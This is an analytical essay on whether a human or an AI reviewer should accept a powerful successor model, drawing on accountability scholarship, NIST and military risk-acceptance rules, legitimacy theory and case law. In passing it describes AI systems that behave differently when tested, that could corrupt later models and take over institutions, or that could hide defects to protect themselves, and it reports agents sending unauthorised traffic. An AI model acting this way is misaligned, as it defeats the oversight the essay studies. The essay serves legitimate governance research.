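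DeBardeleben argues that accountability has a deterrent effect but doesn't measure it, and he admits that the pressure on people is often weak and sometimes unfair. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same claim about AI systems that write, defend and test software. He thinks a person who knows she will have to justify a deployment makes different choices from a system that only maximises a score. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect either.

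Ghanem writes that present rules attach responsibility for an AI system's risks to a named person or organisation, though he concedes that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise. In his account, the accountable person need not approve every action. She can set limits in advance and let the system act alone within them, as long as the organisation can reverse those actions soon enough. Actions outside the limits need approval first, and the system may not take them if there is no time to wait for it.

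Ghanem argues that how much freedom a system should have depends on how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the decision is, how easily an independent method can verify it, and whether an adversary may interfere. Deciding whether to accept the successor is a poor candidate for autonomy on all five criteria, because a mistake would be grave and hard to undo, the decision can wait, no independent test can settle it, and the successor may behave differently when tested. The small training runs that an AI monitor already approves in Anthropic's research are much better candidates.

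### A named owner for the decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) go further and ask for a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. They say a person has control over AI if she can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and also "has something to lose by not doing so". If a company deploys a system despite a serious warning, they want to know who owned that decision, and they won't accept a job title, a committee or the model as the answer.

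Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. It would add the outcome later. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to cover earlier decisions that make a release hard to refuse, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. An outside supervisor would see the whole record, but the public would see a summary without the critics' names, so that a junior researcher could object without damaging her career.

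Like Bovens, they don't count an explanation as accountability unless it can lead to consequences. If the record can't change anything, they write, "the name is decoration". In their scheme, a serious harm or a credible sign that the process failed would trigger a public review. The reviewers would ask whether the officer who made the decision disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left her critics alone. An officer who had done all this would have a defence even if the model turned out to be dangerous, but one who had ignored a warning without giving a written reason would not.

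Rosenbacke and colleagues judge the decision rather than its result because punishing bad results teaches people to avoid difficult decisions, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They acknowledge that their rule reduces this problem without removing it. People who face too much personal exposure will still choose whatever is easiest to defend, and a complicated failure won't always trace back to one person.

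The scheme also covers standing instructions to AI agents. Each agent would need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A policy that lets an AI reviewer accept new models looks like an instruction of this kind, so one person, rather than a board, would have to own it. The decision to accept a successor model would also need an owner, since it is plainly consequential.

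Their evidence that named owners help is thin. They point out that pilots, auditors, judges and surgeons all sign for important decisions, and claim that signing slows none of them and is why all of them are trusted, but they test neither claim. One of their own cases counts against them, since the auditors Arthur Andersen signed the accounts of Enron, the energy company, while Enron was paying them millions. Three of the four writers also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their account is more useful as an explanation of what must back a signature than as evidence that signatures work.

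### What established safety rules let people delegate

Organisations that run dangerous or sensitive systems already reserve final approval for particular people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, sets out such a rule in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published in December 2018. After an agency tests a new computer system, a senior manager called the authorizing official must decide whether the remaining risk to security and privacy is acceptable before the agency may switch the system on. NIST says the purpose of this stage is to provide "organizational accountability".

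The stage has five tasks, and the official can hand over most of them:

1. The system's owner and other staff assemble the evidence. Software may generate the file, and NIST's stated objective is to automate all of its components.
2. The official or a designated representative works out how large the risk is.
3. The official or the representative chooses a response, such as fixing a weakness, but only the official may choose to accept a risk.
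4. The official alone decides whether the risk is acceptable and authorises or refuses the system.
5. The official or the representative reports the decision.

NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) states that "risk acceptance cannot be delegated". The official's representative can take on any of the official's other duties but cannot sign the authorisation. Once the system is running, the official must keep deciding whether the risk remains acceptable, and cannot delegate that decision either.

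An AI company that copied these rules could let agents write the safety case and let the AI reviewer estimate the risk, but the safety officer would have to decide whether to accept that risk. Signing whatever the reviewer recommended would not meet the rules, because NIST makes the official responsible for "reviewing and understanding the assessor findings". The requirement does not show whether officials do this in practice.

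Expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to accept the risk. Under security requirements published by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space systems, authorizing officials must be federal employees. A contractor may understand the system far better than the official but can only advise.

In the US military, the size of a risk determines who may accept it. The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards from weapons and other equipment, and a separate Defense Department instruction specifies who may accept the risks. NDIA (2014), a set of slides from the National Defense Industrial Association, quotes the November 2013 version of that instruction. Before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the programme manager must document that the right person has accepted the risk. The manager may accept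 a low or medium risk. A serious risk needs acceptance from someone more senior, at the level of a programme executive officer, and a high risk needs it from the component acquisition executive, who is more senior still.

Engineers can therefore find and measure hazards and propose remedies, but a programme manager cannot accept a high risk on his own authority. The quoted passage assigns each level of risk to a rank but does not address whether the person at that rank may delegate the decision, so it is less explicit than NIST's ban. MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, also requires a representative of the system's users to formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

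An acceptance also covers only what the official considered. According to other NDIA slides, it holds for a particular system configuration, use and environment. If the risk from a hazard grows, someone has to accept that risk again. By contrast, a board that votes to let an AI reviewer accept future models is accepting systems that don't exist yet.

The rules for a professional engineer's seal focus on how the work is done. In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed engineer to sign and seal plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings. Assistants and software can produce the drawings and calculations, but the engineer can't delegate her professional judgement or lend her seal to someone else. She must normally have directed the work or examined it closely enough to take responsibility for it, though the details vary by state. A licensing board can discipline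 an engineer who seals plans she never supervised or examined, even if the structure never fails.

An article in the National Law Review describes a similar rule in finance. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and themselves, must name the people who supervise their automated systems and can't escape liability by blaming a trading algorithm. The article proposes a comparable supervisor for highly autonomous AI. It also suggests that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. The supervisor would need the power to pause the system and enough knowledge to judge when to do so. Being named would give her a reason to step in early.

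These rules are good evidence that careful institutions separate advice from acceptance and don't let acceptance follow automatically from advice. They are weaker evidence against AI approval. The people who wrote them were mostly separating senior people from junior ones, officials from contractors, or licensed engineers from everyone else. They had no reason to consider a reviewer that might read a safety case better than the official could. A rule's age doesn't show that it draws the right line for such a reviewer. But NIST's reason for drawing the line, that somebody should have to answer for the decision, still applies.

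### When the threat of punishment makes a check worthwhile

Having to answer will change an officer's behaviour only if the likely penalty matters more to her than the effort of checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a safety case properly takes her 1 unit of effort, that 5 per cent of cases are defective, and that a proper check catches 80 per cent of the defects. If she approves a defective case and someone later traces the mistake to her, she suffers a sanction as bad for her as 100 units of effort.

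Without a check, she approves a defective case 5 per cent of the time. With one, she does so 1 per cent of the time, since she still misses a fifth of the defects. If *p* is the chance that someone traces a missed defect to her, then:

expected sanction avoided by checking = 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 × *p* = 4*p*

At a 50 per cent chance of tracing, the check saves her 2 units for an effort of 1, so it is worthwhile. At 20 per cent it saves only 0.8, and a purely self-interested officer would sign without reading. The saving equals the effort at 25 per cent. Many officers would read the case anyway, out of conscience or pride in their work, so the calculation covers only what the threat of punishment adds.

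A long chain of contributors lowers *p* because each person can easily blame someone else. Naming one owner in a record made before the decision raises *p*, and if it rises from 20 to 50 per cent, reading the case becomes worth the officer's while. The AI reviewer faces no personal sanction to multiply by *p*, so any care it takes has to come from how its developers trained it and set it up. DeBardeleben doubts that giving an AI system something to lose would be an improvement, since it might then hide defects to protect its position.

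Punishment can make an officer check, but it can't help her find a flaw that her methods don't reveal. In the same calculation, suppose the successor behaves so differently under test that a careful officer would catch only 20 per cent of the defects. Even if she were certain to be found out, checking would then reduce her expected punishment by at most 1 unit, which only equals the effort of checking.

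Punishing every missed defect is also rather harsh on the careful officer, who is punished even when she checks properly and still misses one. If a forum excused anyone who had made a proper check, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, checking would remove the whole expected sanction of 5*p instead of only 4*p. The break-even chance of tracing would then be 20 per cent. This works only if the forum can tell whether a check was proper.

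An officer can avoid the sanction more easily by refusing every case. If the chance of tracing is 50 per cent, an officer who checks a case and approves it when no defect appears loses 1.5 units on average, counting her effort and the remaining risk of a sanction. She loses nothing by refusing in this calculation, but in a real company she would probably lose a great deal, because her employer wants to use the AI model. Depending on which pressure is stronger, the same sanction could lead her to check carefully, refuse everything, or approve cases without checking them.

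The sanction also has an upper limit, because a person has only so much to lose. Suppose a missed defect would do 10,000 units of harm to other people, while the officer's punishment could do at most 100 units of harm to her. A check that cuts the chance of a missed defect by 4 percentage points is then worth 400 units to other people but at most 4 to her. If the check takes her 10 units of effort, she has no selfish reason to do it, although everyone else would want her to. For very dangerous models, the fear of punishment may therefore be enough to motivate a routine check but not the long and difficult investigation that the danger calls for.

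### Catastrophes that leave nobody to do the punishing

A mistake can be traced only if someone survives it and still has the power to investigate. Suppose the successor corrupts the next model, which then kills most people or takes control of the institutions that would hold an inquiry. No court would try the safety officer and no board would dismiss her. With no chance of the mistake being traced, checking would not spare her any punishment. The threat of punishment would therefore be missing from the approvals where a mistake is worst, and in those cases the human approver would be no easier to punish than the AI reviewer.

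Many missed defects would do less damage than this, so some deterrent would remain. If the chance of tracing an ordinary failure were 50 per cent, but half of all missed defects led to catastrophes that nobody could investigate, the overall chance would fall to 25 per cent, and checking would be only just worth the effort. An officer who cared only about avoiding punishment would also look hardest for flaws that might cause an embarrassing and traceable accident, and spend little time on flaws that might kill everyone.

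A human approver also has reason to be careful because a catastrophe might kill her too, and this reason doesn't depend on any forum surviving. But sharing the danger hasn't been enough to make companies stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and has stayed in his job. He may well think that he can reduce the risk by staying. They also report that the leaders of the largest AI companies called the pace of progress too fast and said that none of them could slow down alone. People can take a danger seriously and still contribute to it when they think their competitors will continue anyway.

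A better reply is to punish careless approval before it does any harm. A garage can dismiss a mechanic for signing inspection sheets without looking at the brakes, whether or not any lorry has crashed. The officer's conduct can likewise be inspected the day after she signs. In the scheme Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, a credible sign of process failure is enough to start a public review, even without an accident. They don't set a penalty, but the earlier calculation can include one.

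Suppose an auditor examines one approval in ten, and an officer who signed without examining the case receives a penalty of 20 units. Signing without examining the case now adds 2 units to her expected loss. The table shows her expected loss for each case, including the effort of checking.

| Chance of tracing a missed defect | Check the case | Sign unread, no audits | Sign unread, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
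| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With audits, she does better by checking in every row, even the last, where nobody will ever trace a missed defect. Auditing one approval in twenty would make her exactly indifferent in that row. The penalty is only a fifth of the original sanction. It can be this small because the auditor can find carelessness without waiting for a rare defect to cause a disaster.

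All this assumes that the auditor can tell whether an officer read a case before approving it. If the auditor recognises only half of the unread cases, the expected penalty falls to 1 unit, and officers gain nothing by checking when tracing is impossible. Wrongly accusing officers who did read the case weakens the incentive further, because reading it then protects them less.

The officer might also fake the evidence. Suppose she can write convincing notes about a case she hasn't read for 0.3 units of effort. If the chance of tracing is 20 per cent, she loses 1.2 units by checking and 1.3 by faking, so checking is still slightly better for her. If tracing is impossible, she loses 1 unit by checking and only 0.3 by faking, so she will fake, and the audit would produce only paperwork in the situation it was meant to deal with.

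Auditors could make faking harder by looking for evidence that is hard to produce by writing notes alone, such as experiments that the officer asked researchers to repeat or decisions that changed after a challenge. They could also plant cases with known defects among the real ones, which Ghanem recommends as a way to keep human reviewers alert. Approving a single planted defect would prove little, because a careful officer misses one in five. If her misses are independent, she would miss three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so three in a row would be good grounds for an inquiry.

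The audit also has to come soon enough. In the OpenAI incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The prospect of an audit two months later may still deter an officer from signing carelessly. But if she has already done so, a late audit can lead to her punishment but can't prevent damage the model does in the meantime. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the company would do better to have acceptance take effect only after the time for an audit has passed.

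Somebody must also be willing to impose the penalty. A company that wants to use its new model quickly has little incentive to punish an officer for approving it quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving oversight to a supervisor whom the company does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. Even such a supervisor may be reluctant to act. The researchers note that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. If officers come to expect the same restraint from a supervisor of AI companies, a 10 per cent chance of an audit will not deter them.

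Punishing carelessness before harm occurs keeps the deterrent working for the worst catastrophes, but makes it less specific to the person who signs. An auditor could also examine how the directors tested an AI reviewer before they let it accept models, and penalise them for careless testing. That threat would give the directors a reason to choose a good reviewer, but it would not give anyone a reason to read the successor's own safety case. A flaw that appears only in the safety case could get past even a carefully tested reviewer.

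## The argument from legitimacy and public authority

Suppose the AI reviewer correctly accepts the successor model, which then helps build the next model without corrupting it. Nobody gets hurt, so nobody needs to take the blame for anything. Yet the company exposed a great many people to the risk of a catastrophe without giving them a say. They could reasonably ask what gave the reviewer, or the company, the right to take that risk.

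Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. Whether someone has that right is a separate question from whether they can be blamed. A judge who convicts someone without reading the evidence has the right to decide but deserves blame for how she used it. A retired judge who walks into a courtroom and announces a flawless verdict deserves little blame, but his verdict has no force because he no longer has the right to give one.

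### The argument in premises

The argument against AI approval runs as follows:

1. Accepting a powerful model exposes many people to a risk of grave harm, and they have not consented to it.
2. A decision to impose such a risk needs public authority, which means that the people exposed must have authorised the decision-maker through their political institutions.
3. An AI reviewer has no public authority, and it cannot give the company any by approving a model.
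4. So an AI reviewer has no right to accept a powerful model.

The first premise applies only to some acceptances. The small training runs that an AI monitor approves in Anthropic's research endanger nobody, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking their permission. But a legislature has decided who may drive, how fast and with what insurance, so the public has authorised driving in general, though not each journey. Driving therefore fits the premise if public authority can come from general rules. The example also suggests that a company might not need separate public permission for every model.

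The third premise is true today, but a legislature might one day give an AI system authority by statute. The argument would then depend on whether a statute can give public authority to a machine.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. He holds that legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that this reliance limits both. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. People may still supervise such a system.

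Danaher models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that good results alone don't make a government legitimate, even if one group is better than everyone else at achieving them, because people subject to power must be able to accept it for reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms may be even harder to understand than experts. He also counts good results as part of legitimacy, since a procedure can treat everyone with respect and still lead to disaster.

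Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that public decisions could become similarly opaque. He thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a system's decisions, though not every technical detail, and that knowing its general purpose isn't enough. By that standard, telling the public that the AI reviewer "checks whether models are safe" would explain very little.

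Danaher's argument concerns laws, trials and regulations, which coerce people. An acceptance decision does not, so his argument applies to it only if imposing a grave risk also requires public authority. He also doubts the obvious remedy, human review. The reviewer may be unable to follow the system. Even if she can, most citizens can't and have to trust her, so rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. A safety officer who carefully examines the successor's case would be one of those experts.

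Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks the standards we apply to human rulers apply to them with less force. This is a good objection to treating the AI reviewer as a bad ruler, but it doesn't excuse the company. If the company owes the public an explanation, it may breach that duty by installing a reviewer whose decisions nobody can explain.

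### Lazar on the duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the powerful do owe such an explanation. For any use of power, he asks what the powerful decide, how they decide it, and who has the right to decide. Making a good decision settles only the first question. To exercise power in the right way, the powerful must keep within limits, follow rules that people know in advance, and be subject to challenge and removal. They have the right to exercise it only if the political community authorises them through democratic processes.

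People can't check any of this if the powerful act in secret. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. She can't show that she has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any. He therefore wants an audit trail that runs from each decision, through the people who made or authorised it, back to the public. For the successor, the trail would run from the reviewer to the board that adopted the policy, but would not reach the public.

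In Lazar's view, companies owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and not just to the individuals a decision affects. They don't have to publish everything. An army can explain its methods in a secure setting to the representatives of the people it defends, without revealing them to its enemies. An AI company that feared helping attackers could do the same.

Lazar's strictest standards apply to governing, by which he means setting and enforcing the rules of an institution. A released model arguably governs its users when it refuses their requests, and Lazar gives GPT-4 as an example. The successor works inside the company and sets no rules for anyone outside it, although it may be far more dangerous. Applying the same standards to internal use requires a further premise, that endangering people on a large scale resembles governing them. This premise goes beyond Lazar's argument,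 but it seems reasonable because he defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects and holds it to higher standards as the stakes rise.

### Why a correct decision can still be illegitimate

Lazar argues that using power wisely is not enough to give someone the right to it, though some philosophers think it is. Citizens with a wise and kindly dictator still have a reason to remove him, because they are not his equals and do not govern themselves. Lazar compares a society that relies on inscrutable systems to a man who makes every choice by his horoscope and, by luck, does well. The man is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A public that accepts models because an inscrutable reviewer recommends them is in a similar position, even if the reviewer has never made a mistake.

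Lazar answers the objection that people care more about being safe than about being in charge, just as patients would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has three advantages: trials can show that the treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. None of these can be assumed for the successor. Nobody can run a trial with hundreds of catastrophes, and the company profits from a model whose worst risks fall mostly on other people. His answer is weaker for ordinary failures, such as compliance with jailbreaks, because researchers can measure how often a reviewer misses those.

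Lazar also allows that a sufficiently good purpose can justify power without authority, if nothing less objectionable would achieve it. If the reviewer catches dangerous models that people would have accepted, the company could keep most of that benefit by letting the reviewer advise and leaving the final decision to someone with authority. To justify giving the reviewer the final decision, the company would need evidence that people often overrule it wrongly or can't decide in time.

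Authority matters less for rejecting a model than for approving one. A rejection may cost the company money and delay a useful product, but it doesn't expose the public to the model. An AI reviewer that could only reject models would therefore raise a much smaller legitimacy problem.

### When the reviewer explains itself

Suppose a parliamentary committee asks why the company accepted the successor, and the company sends the reasons that the reviewer wrote. Even if those reasons are clear, detailed and persuasive, they may not meet the duty to explain, because Lazar requires a justified understanding and not just the feeling of one. The committee is no better placed than the directors to know whether those reasons produced the decision. Asking the reviewer to confirm them would not help, because the committee would still be relying on the reviewer's honesty.

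Another problem is that the pages show, at best, only that accepting the successor was a good decision, which Lazar calls a "mere justification". The committee also needs to know who set the safety standard, who chose the reviewer and the evidence, and who could have stopped the acceptance. The reviewer may not know this, so the company itself has to tell the committee.

Lazar thinks institutions can mostly explain decisions by describing their rules, evidence and procedures, whether people or computers apply them, so he doesn't ask for an account of what happens inside an AI model. He also wants to know whether a decision was robust. The company could test this by giving the reviewer the same safety case with its sections reordered. If the reviewer rejected that version, the original acceptance would have been partly luck.

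A company could produce all of this without a human approver. Lazar even accepts explanations of a whole decision system instead of each decision, depending on the stakes and what is practical. Approvals of powerful models are few and the stakes are enormous, so it seems fair to demand an explanation of each one. The duty to explain therefore makes AI approval harder to justify, but only the lack of authority could rule it out.

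### How far the law lets public authority travel

Public law has long dealt with officials who want others to make their decisions. In the United States, federal agencies may not hire contractors for "inherently governmental" functions, which are so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) gives examples, including commanding troops, controlling prosecutions, deciding agency policy and approving federal licences. Contractors may generally supply analysis, technical evaluations and inspections, so a contractor can inspect a plant for the official who must decide whether to approve its licence.

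Contractors may also make a few decisions within narrow limits, such as selling government property at prices within a range set by the agency. A board policy that tells an AI reviewer which models it may accept is somewhat similar, but reviewing a safety case takes far more judgment than selling within a price range. The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* describes two tests for whether a function is inherently governmental, one based on its nature and the other on how much discretion it involves. There is a strong case that accepting a dangerous model on the public's behalf would meet both.

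If Congress created a licence for powerful models, then, an agency couldn't pay a contractor to grant it. The ban covers only federal contracts for services, so it doesn't apply to a company accepting its own model. Its drafters were thinking about contractors, not about software that an agency runs for itself. The ban also isn't a firm constitutional barrier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, the executive might still be able to contract out a function after a court had declared it inherently governmental.

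The US Supreme Court was stricter in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry if representatives of most miners agreed. The Court held that Congress could not give private parties such power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. An AI developer that could accept models on behalf of the public would have a similar conflict of interest, and so might a reviewer it built and controlled.

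The decision applies narrowly. The Court also relied on a restrictive view of Congress's power over commerce, which it soon abandoned. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. It reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) about a private company that helps a federal agency run a telecommunications subsidy. Private parties may do a great deal if a public body keeps the final say. The doctrine also limits what Congress may give away, and AI companies' power to accept their own models comes from owning them, not from Congress.

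The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is closer to AI approval because it concerned a letter that a computer had helped to write. A tax officer entered some details into a template program, which produced a letter telling Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum, described as including interest. He paid it, but the tax office then demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive the rest. A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed. They held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the legal concept of a decision has to change as technology changes how governments decide.

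On the majority's reasoning, an acceptance by a regulator's AI reviewer might not be a decision. That seems to support the argument against AI approval, but it could hurt the people the argument is meant to protect. Mr Pintarich lost because the letter he relied on did not contain a decision, and people endangered by an AI acceptance might likewise have no decision to challenge in court. If an officer signed the reviewer's recommendation without reading it, that might not be a decision either, because she would have reached no conclusion of her own.

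The case is weak authority for anything broader, because it concerned a human officer's mistake under a particular tax statute, not a system that someone had authorised to decide. Parliaments can also change the result. Several Australian statutes already treat a computer's output as the responsible official's decision, so automated decisions are possible under Australian law, but legislation has to provide for them.

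### The objection that company officers have no mandate either

The safety officer has no public authority either, since nobody elected her and no public body appointed her. The same is true of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions under Anthropic's policy. The third premise remains true if any of these people replaces the AI reviewer in it, so the argument applies equally to examined human approval. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because a supporter who accepts the objection has no reason yet to prefer the officer to the reviewer.

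A company might claim that its customers have agreed to its terms. Lazar is sceptical of this kind of consent, because one person's agreement can burden others and people often have no reasonable alternative. The appeal to consent is even weaker for catastrophic risks, which extend to people who have never used the company's products.

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) defends a version of the idea that the right to decide belongs to whoever bears the consequences, applying it to AI agents at work in businesses. Suppose an agent at a bank is about to change a setting that affects payments. The model's provider sees only a command. The bank knows which services depend on the setting and whose approval the change needs, and it has to answer to its customers if payments fail. Wang concludes that the bank should have final authority over the change, because giving it to the provider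 would create "authority without consequence".

Wang compares official frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none gives providers sole authority over such actions. The EU's comes closest, but it still places duties on businesses that use AI. The comparison shows how governments divide responsibility but doesn't establish that the division is right. Wang works for a company and acknowledges being closer to one proposed solution than to its rivals. He had introduced that solution, a system for recording and approving agents' actions, in earlier work.

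Wang does not apply the principle to acceptance decisions. He gives the provider default authority over whether to release or scale up a frontier model, because the provider sees the evidence of danger first. Lazar denies that knowledge alone gives anyone the right to decide. If authority should instead go to those who bear the consequences, the public has a better claim than the provider, since it would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. In the case of the successor, the company is both provider and user, so Wang's approach would leave it in charge on both counts, although the worst consequences would fall on people outside it.

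### Public decision, public review or public control

Someone who still thinks public authority matters can answer the objection in three ways. The most direct is to agree that company officers lack the right to accept dangerous models, and to give the decision to a public body, as governments do with licences for nuclear plants. This answer accepts the second premise literally, and it is the only one of the three under which someone with a public mandate examines each case.

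Licensing would be hard to apply to every acceptance decision, because companies make many of them internally and a licensing body could probably handle only the most dangerous. The body might also lack the expertise to judge a safety case without an AI reviewer of its own, which would raise the question of AI approval again inside the agency. And a national agency has a mandate only from its own citizens, while a catastrophe could kill people anywhere.

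Alternatively, companies could decide under public rules and review. This is how the law treats driving, and it resembles the coal scheme that the Supreme Court upheld in 1940. A legislature would set the safety standard, and a regulator could inspect and overturn companies' decisions to accept models. The safety officer's authority would then come from the law rather than from her employer. Legislatures have begun to impose duties on AI developers, though a duty to report is much less than a public standard for accepting models.

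But a law that can authorise an officer can also authorise an AI reviewer. For instance, it might allow AI reviewers to accept models below a certain level of danger, provided a regulator has tested the reviewers. Anyone who answers the objection by appealing to legal authority therefore has to give up the claim that AI approval can never be legitimate.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, supports putting public control at this earlier stage. He argues that checking a system's outputs comes too late, because the people who set its goals have already made the important choices. In his invented example, a city lets a management system set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well, although officials keep reviewing the results and no single decision looks wrong. He wants elected officials to settle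 in advance what a system may pursue, what data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The reviewer's policy involves a similar choice, because somebody has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Under the current arrangements, that would be the board.

The last answer is that human approvers have no mandate but are easier to bring under public control than AI reviewers. A legislature can summon a safety officer, question her under oath and bar her from the job. She can also refuse to sign, or warn a regulator. Similarly, The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that disagreement among government officials creates a resistance to concentrated power that the founders of the United States took for granted. A company could replace an AI reviewer that kept rejecting models without anyone outside knowing, but an officer dismissed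 for the same reason could tell people what happened.

This is a conditional reason to prefer human approval. A regulator could also require the company to keep every version of the AI reviewer, and could test it on thousands of planted safety cases, which it could not do with a human officer. People give in to their employers too. Which approver is easier to control depends on what powers the regulator has and whether it uses them. Public rules and review seem the most workable basis for most acceptances, with a public decision for the few most dangerous models. A human approver would then be one useful means of control among several. Unless a public body can question or overrule the officer, her signature gives the people at risk no more say than the reviewer's approval would.

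## The argument that responsibility stays with those who delegate

The company's directors had to vote to let the AI reviewer accept models. They chose the reviewer, they knew that a wrong acceptance could hurt a great many people, and they could have left the decision with the safety officer. If the successor later does harm, the directors can answer for having given the final decision to software, so an investigator doesn't need to find a person who made it.

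A similar case is a garage owner who buys a machine to inspect brakes and sign the inspection sheets. Its maker tells him that it will pass one in every hundred lorries that have bad brakes. When one of those lorries hits a cyclist, the owner can truthfully say that he never saw it and had no way of knowing about its brakes. But the cyclist's complaint is that he deliberately put a machine he knew would make mistakes in charge of brakes. His ignorance is a poor excuse because he had arranged for nobody to look at the lorry.

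He may still have done nothing wrong. If his mechanics used to pass three bad lorries in every hundred, the machine has made the roads safer. The argument is only that he is the one who has to justify using the machine, and that he is to blame if he can't, because he handed over the inspections deliberately, knew that mistakes would be dangerous, and had an alternative.

Directors who openly adopt AI approval are in the same position. Responsibility is less clear when human approval is only nominal. A safety officer who signs an unread file has delegated knowingly, but her managers may never have decided to delegate. Perhaps they sent her a few more files each month as the AI reviewer improved, until she couldn't have read them all. The argument is weakest here because it assumes a decision to delegate, and the managers never made one. They may be at fault for not noticing the change, but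 that is a different and less serious fault.

### Commanding a machine

Himmelreich defends a version of this view for military commanders. He accepts one of Matthias's conditions, that responsibility requires control, and asks what a commander controls when she sends out an autonomous weapon. On his definition, she controls an outcome when there is an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. Both parts of the definition must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky coincidence doesn't count as control.

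A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound controls whether the compound is bombed. If she tells it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she doesn't control which targets it hits, because in similar situations it might have hit another target or none, but she does control whether anyone in the region is at risk of being hit. Himmelreich compares a killer who puts two captives in a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he had no control over which captive died.

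Himmelreich accepts a surprising consequence of this. If the weapon bombs soldiers who were trying to surrender, the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing itself. He acknowledges that other philosophers avoid this result by using a weaker definition of control, allowing that people can be responsible for bad luck, or tracing responsibility back to an earlier act that the person did control. The choice of theory makes little practical difference to the company, because the directors have to answer for exposing people to a reviewer that might accept a dangerous model whichever theory is right.

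A person can have to answer for an outcome without being to blame for it. In another of Himmelreich's examples, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. She owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, even if the attempt was justified. She is to blame only if she was reckless or negligent, which depends on her evidence and on the duties of her job. Himmelreich also doubts that lack of foresight would excuse a military commander, because the standard of foresight rises with the stakes and anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong target.

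He limits his claim to commanders who could have kept the weapon at base, where it would have posed no risk. The directors meet this condition only if they can decline to use the successor at all, because both the reviewer and the safety officer may miss the flaw. They normally can, although they may dislike the consequences. They therefore have to justify the whole decision to go ahead with a dangerous model under this particular safeguard, and comparing the reviewer's error rate with the officer's is only part of that justification.

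### Working with a machine

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that people who delegate to a machine remain responsible because the machine doesn't act alone. Unpredictability doesn't excuse them, since someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, even though she can't predict or control it. On this view, a machine would threaten human responsibility only if it were an agent in its own right, acting independently of people.

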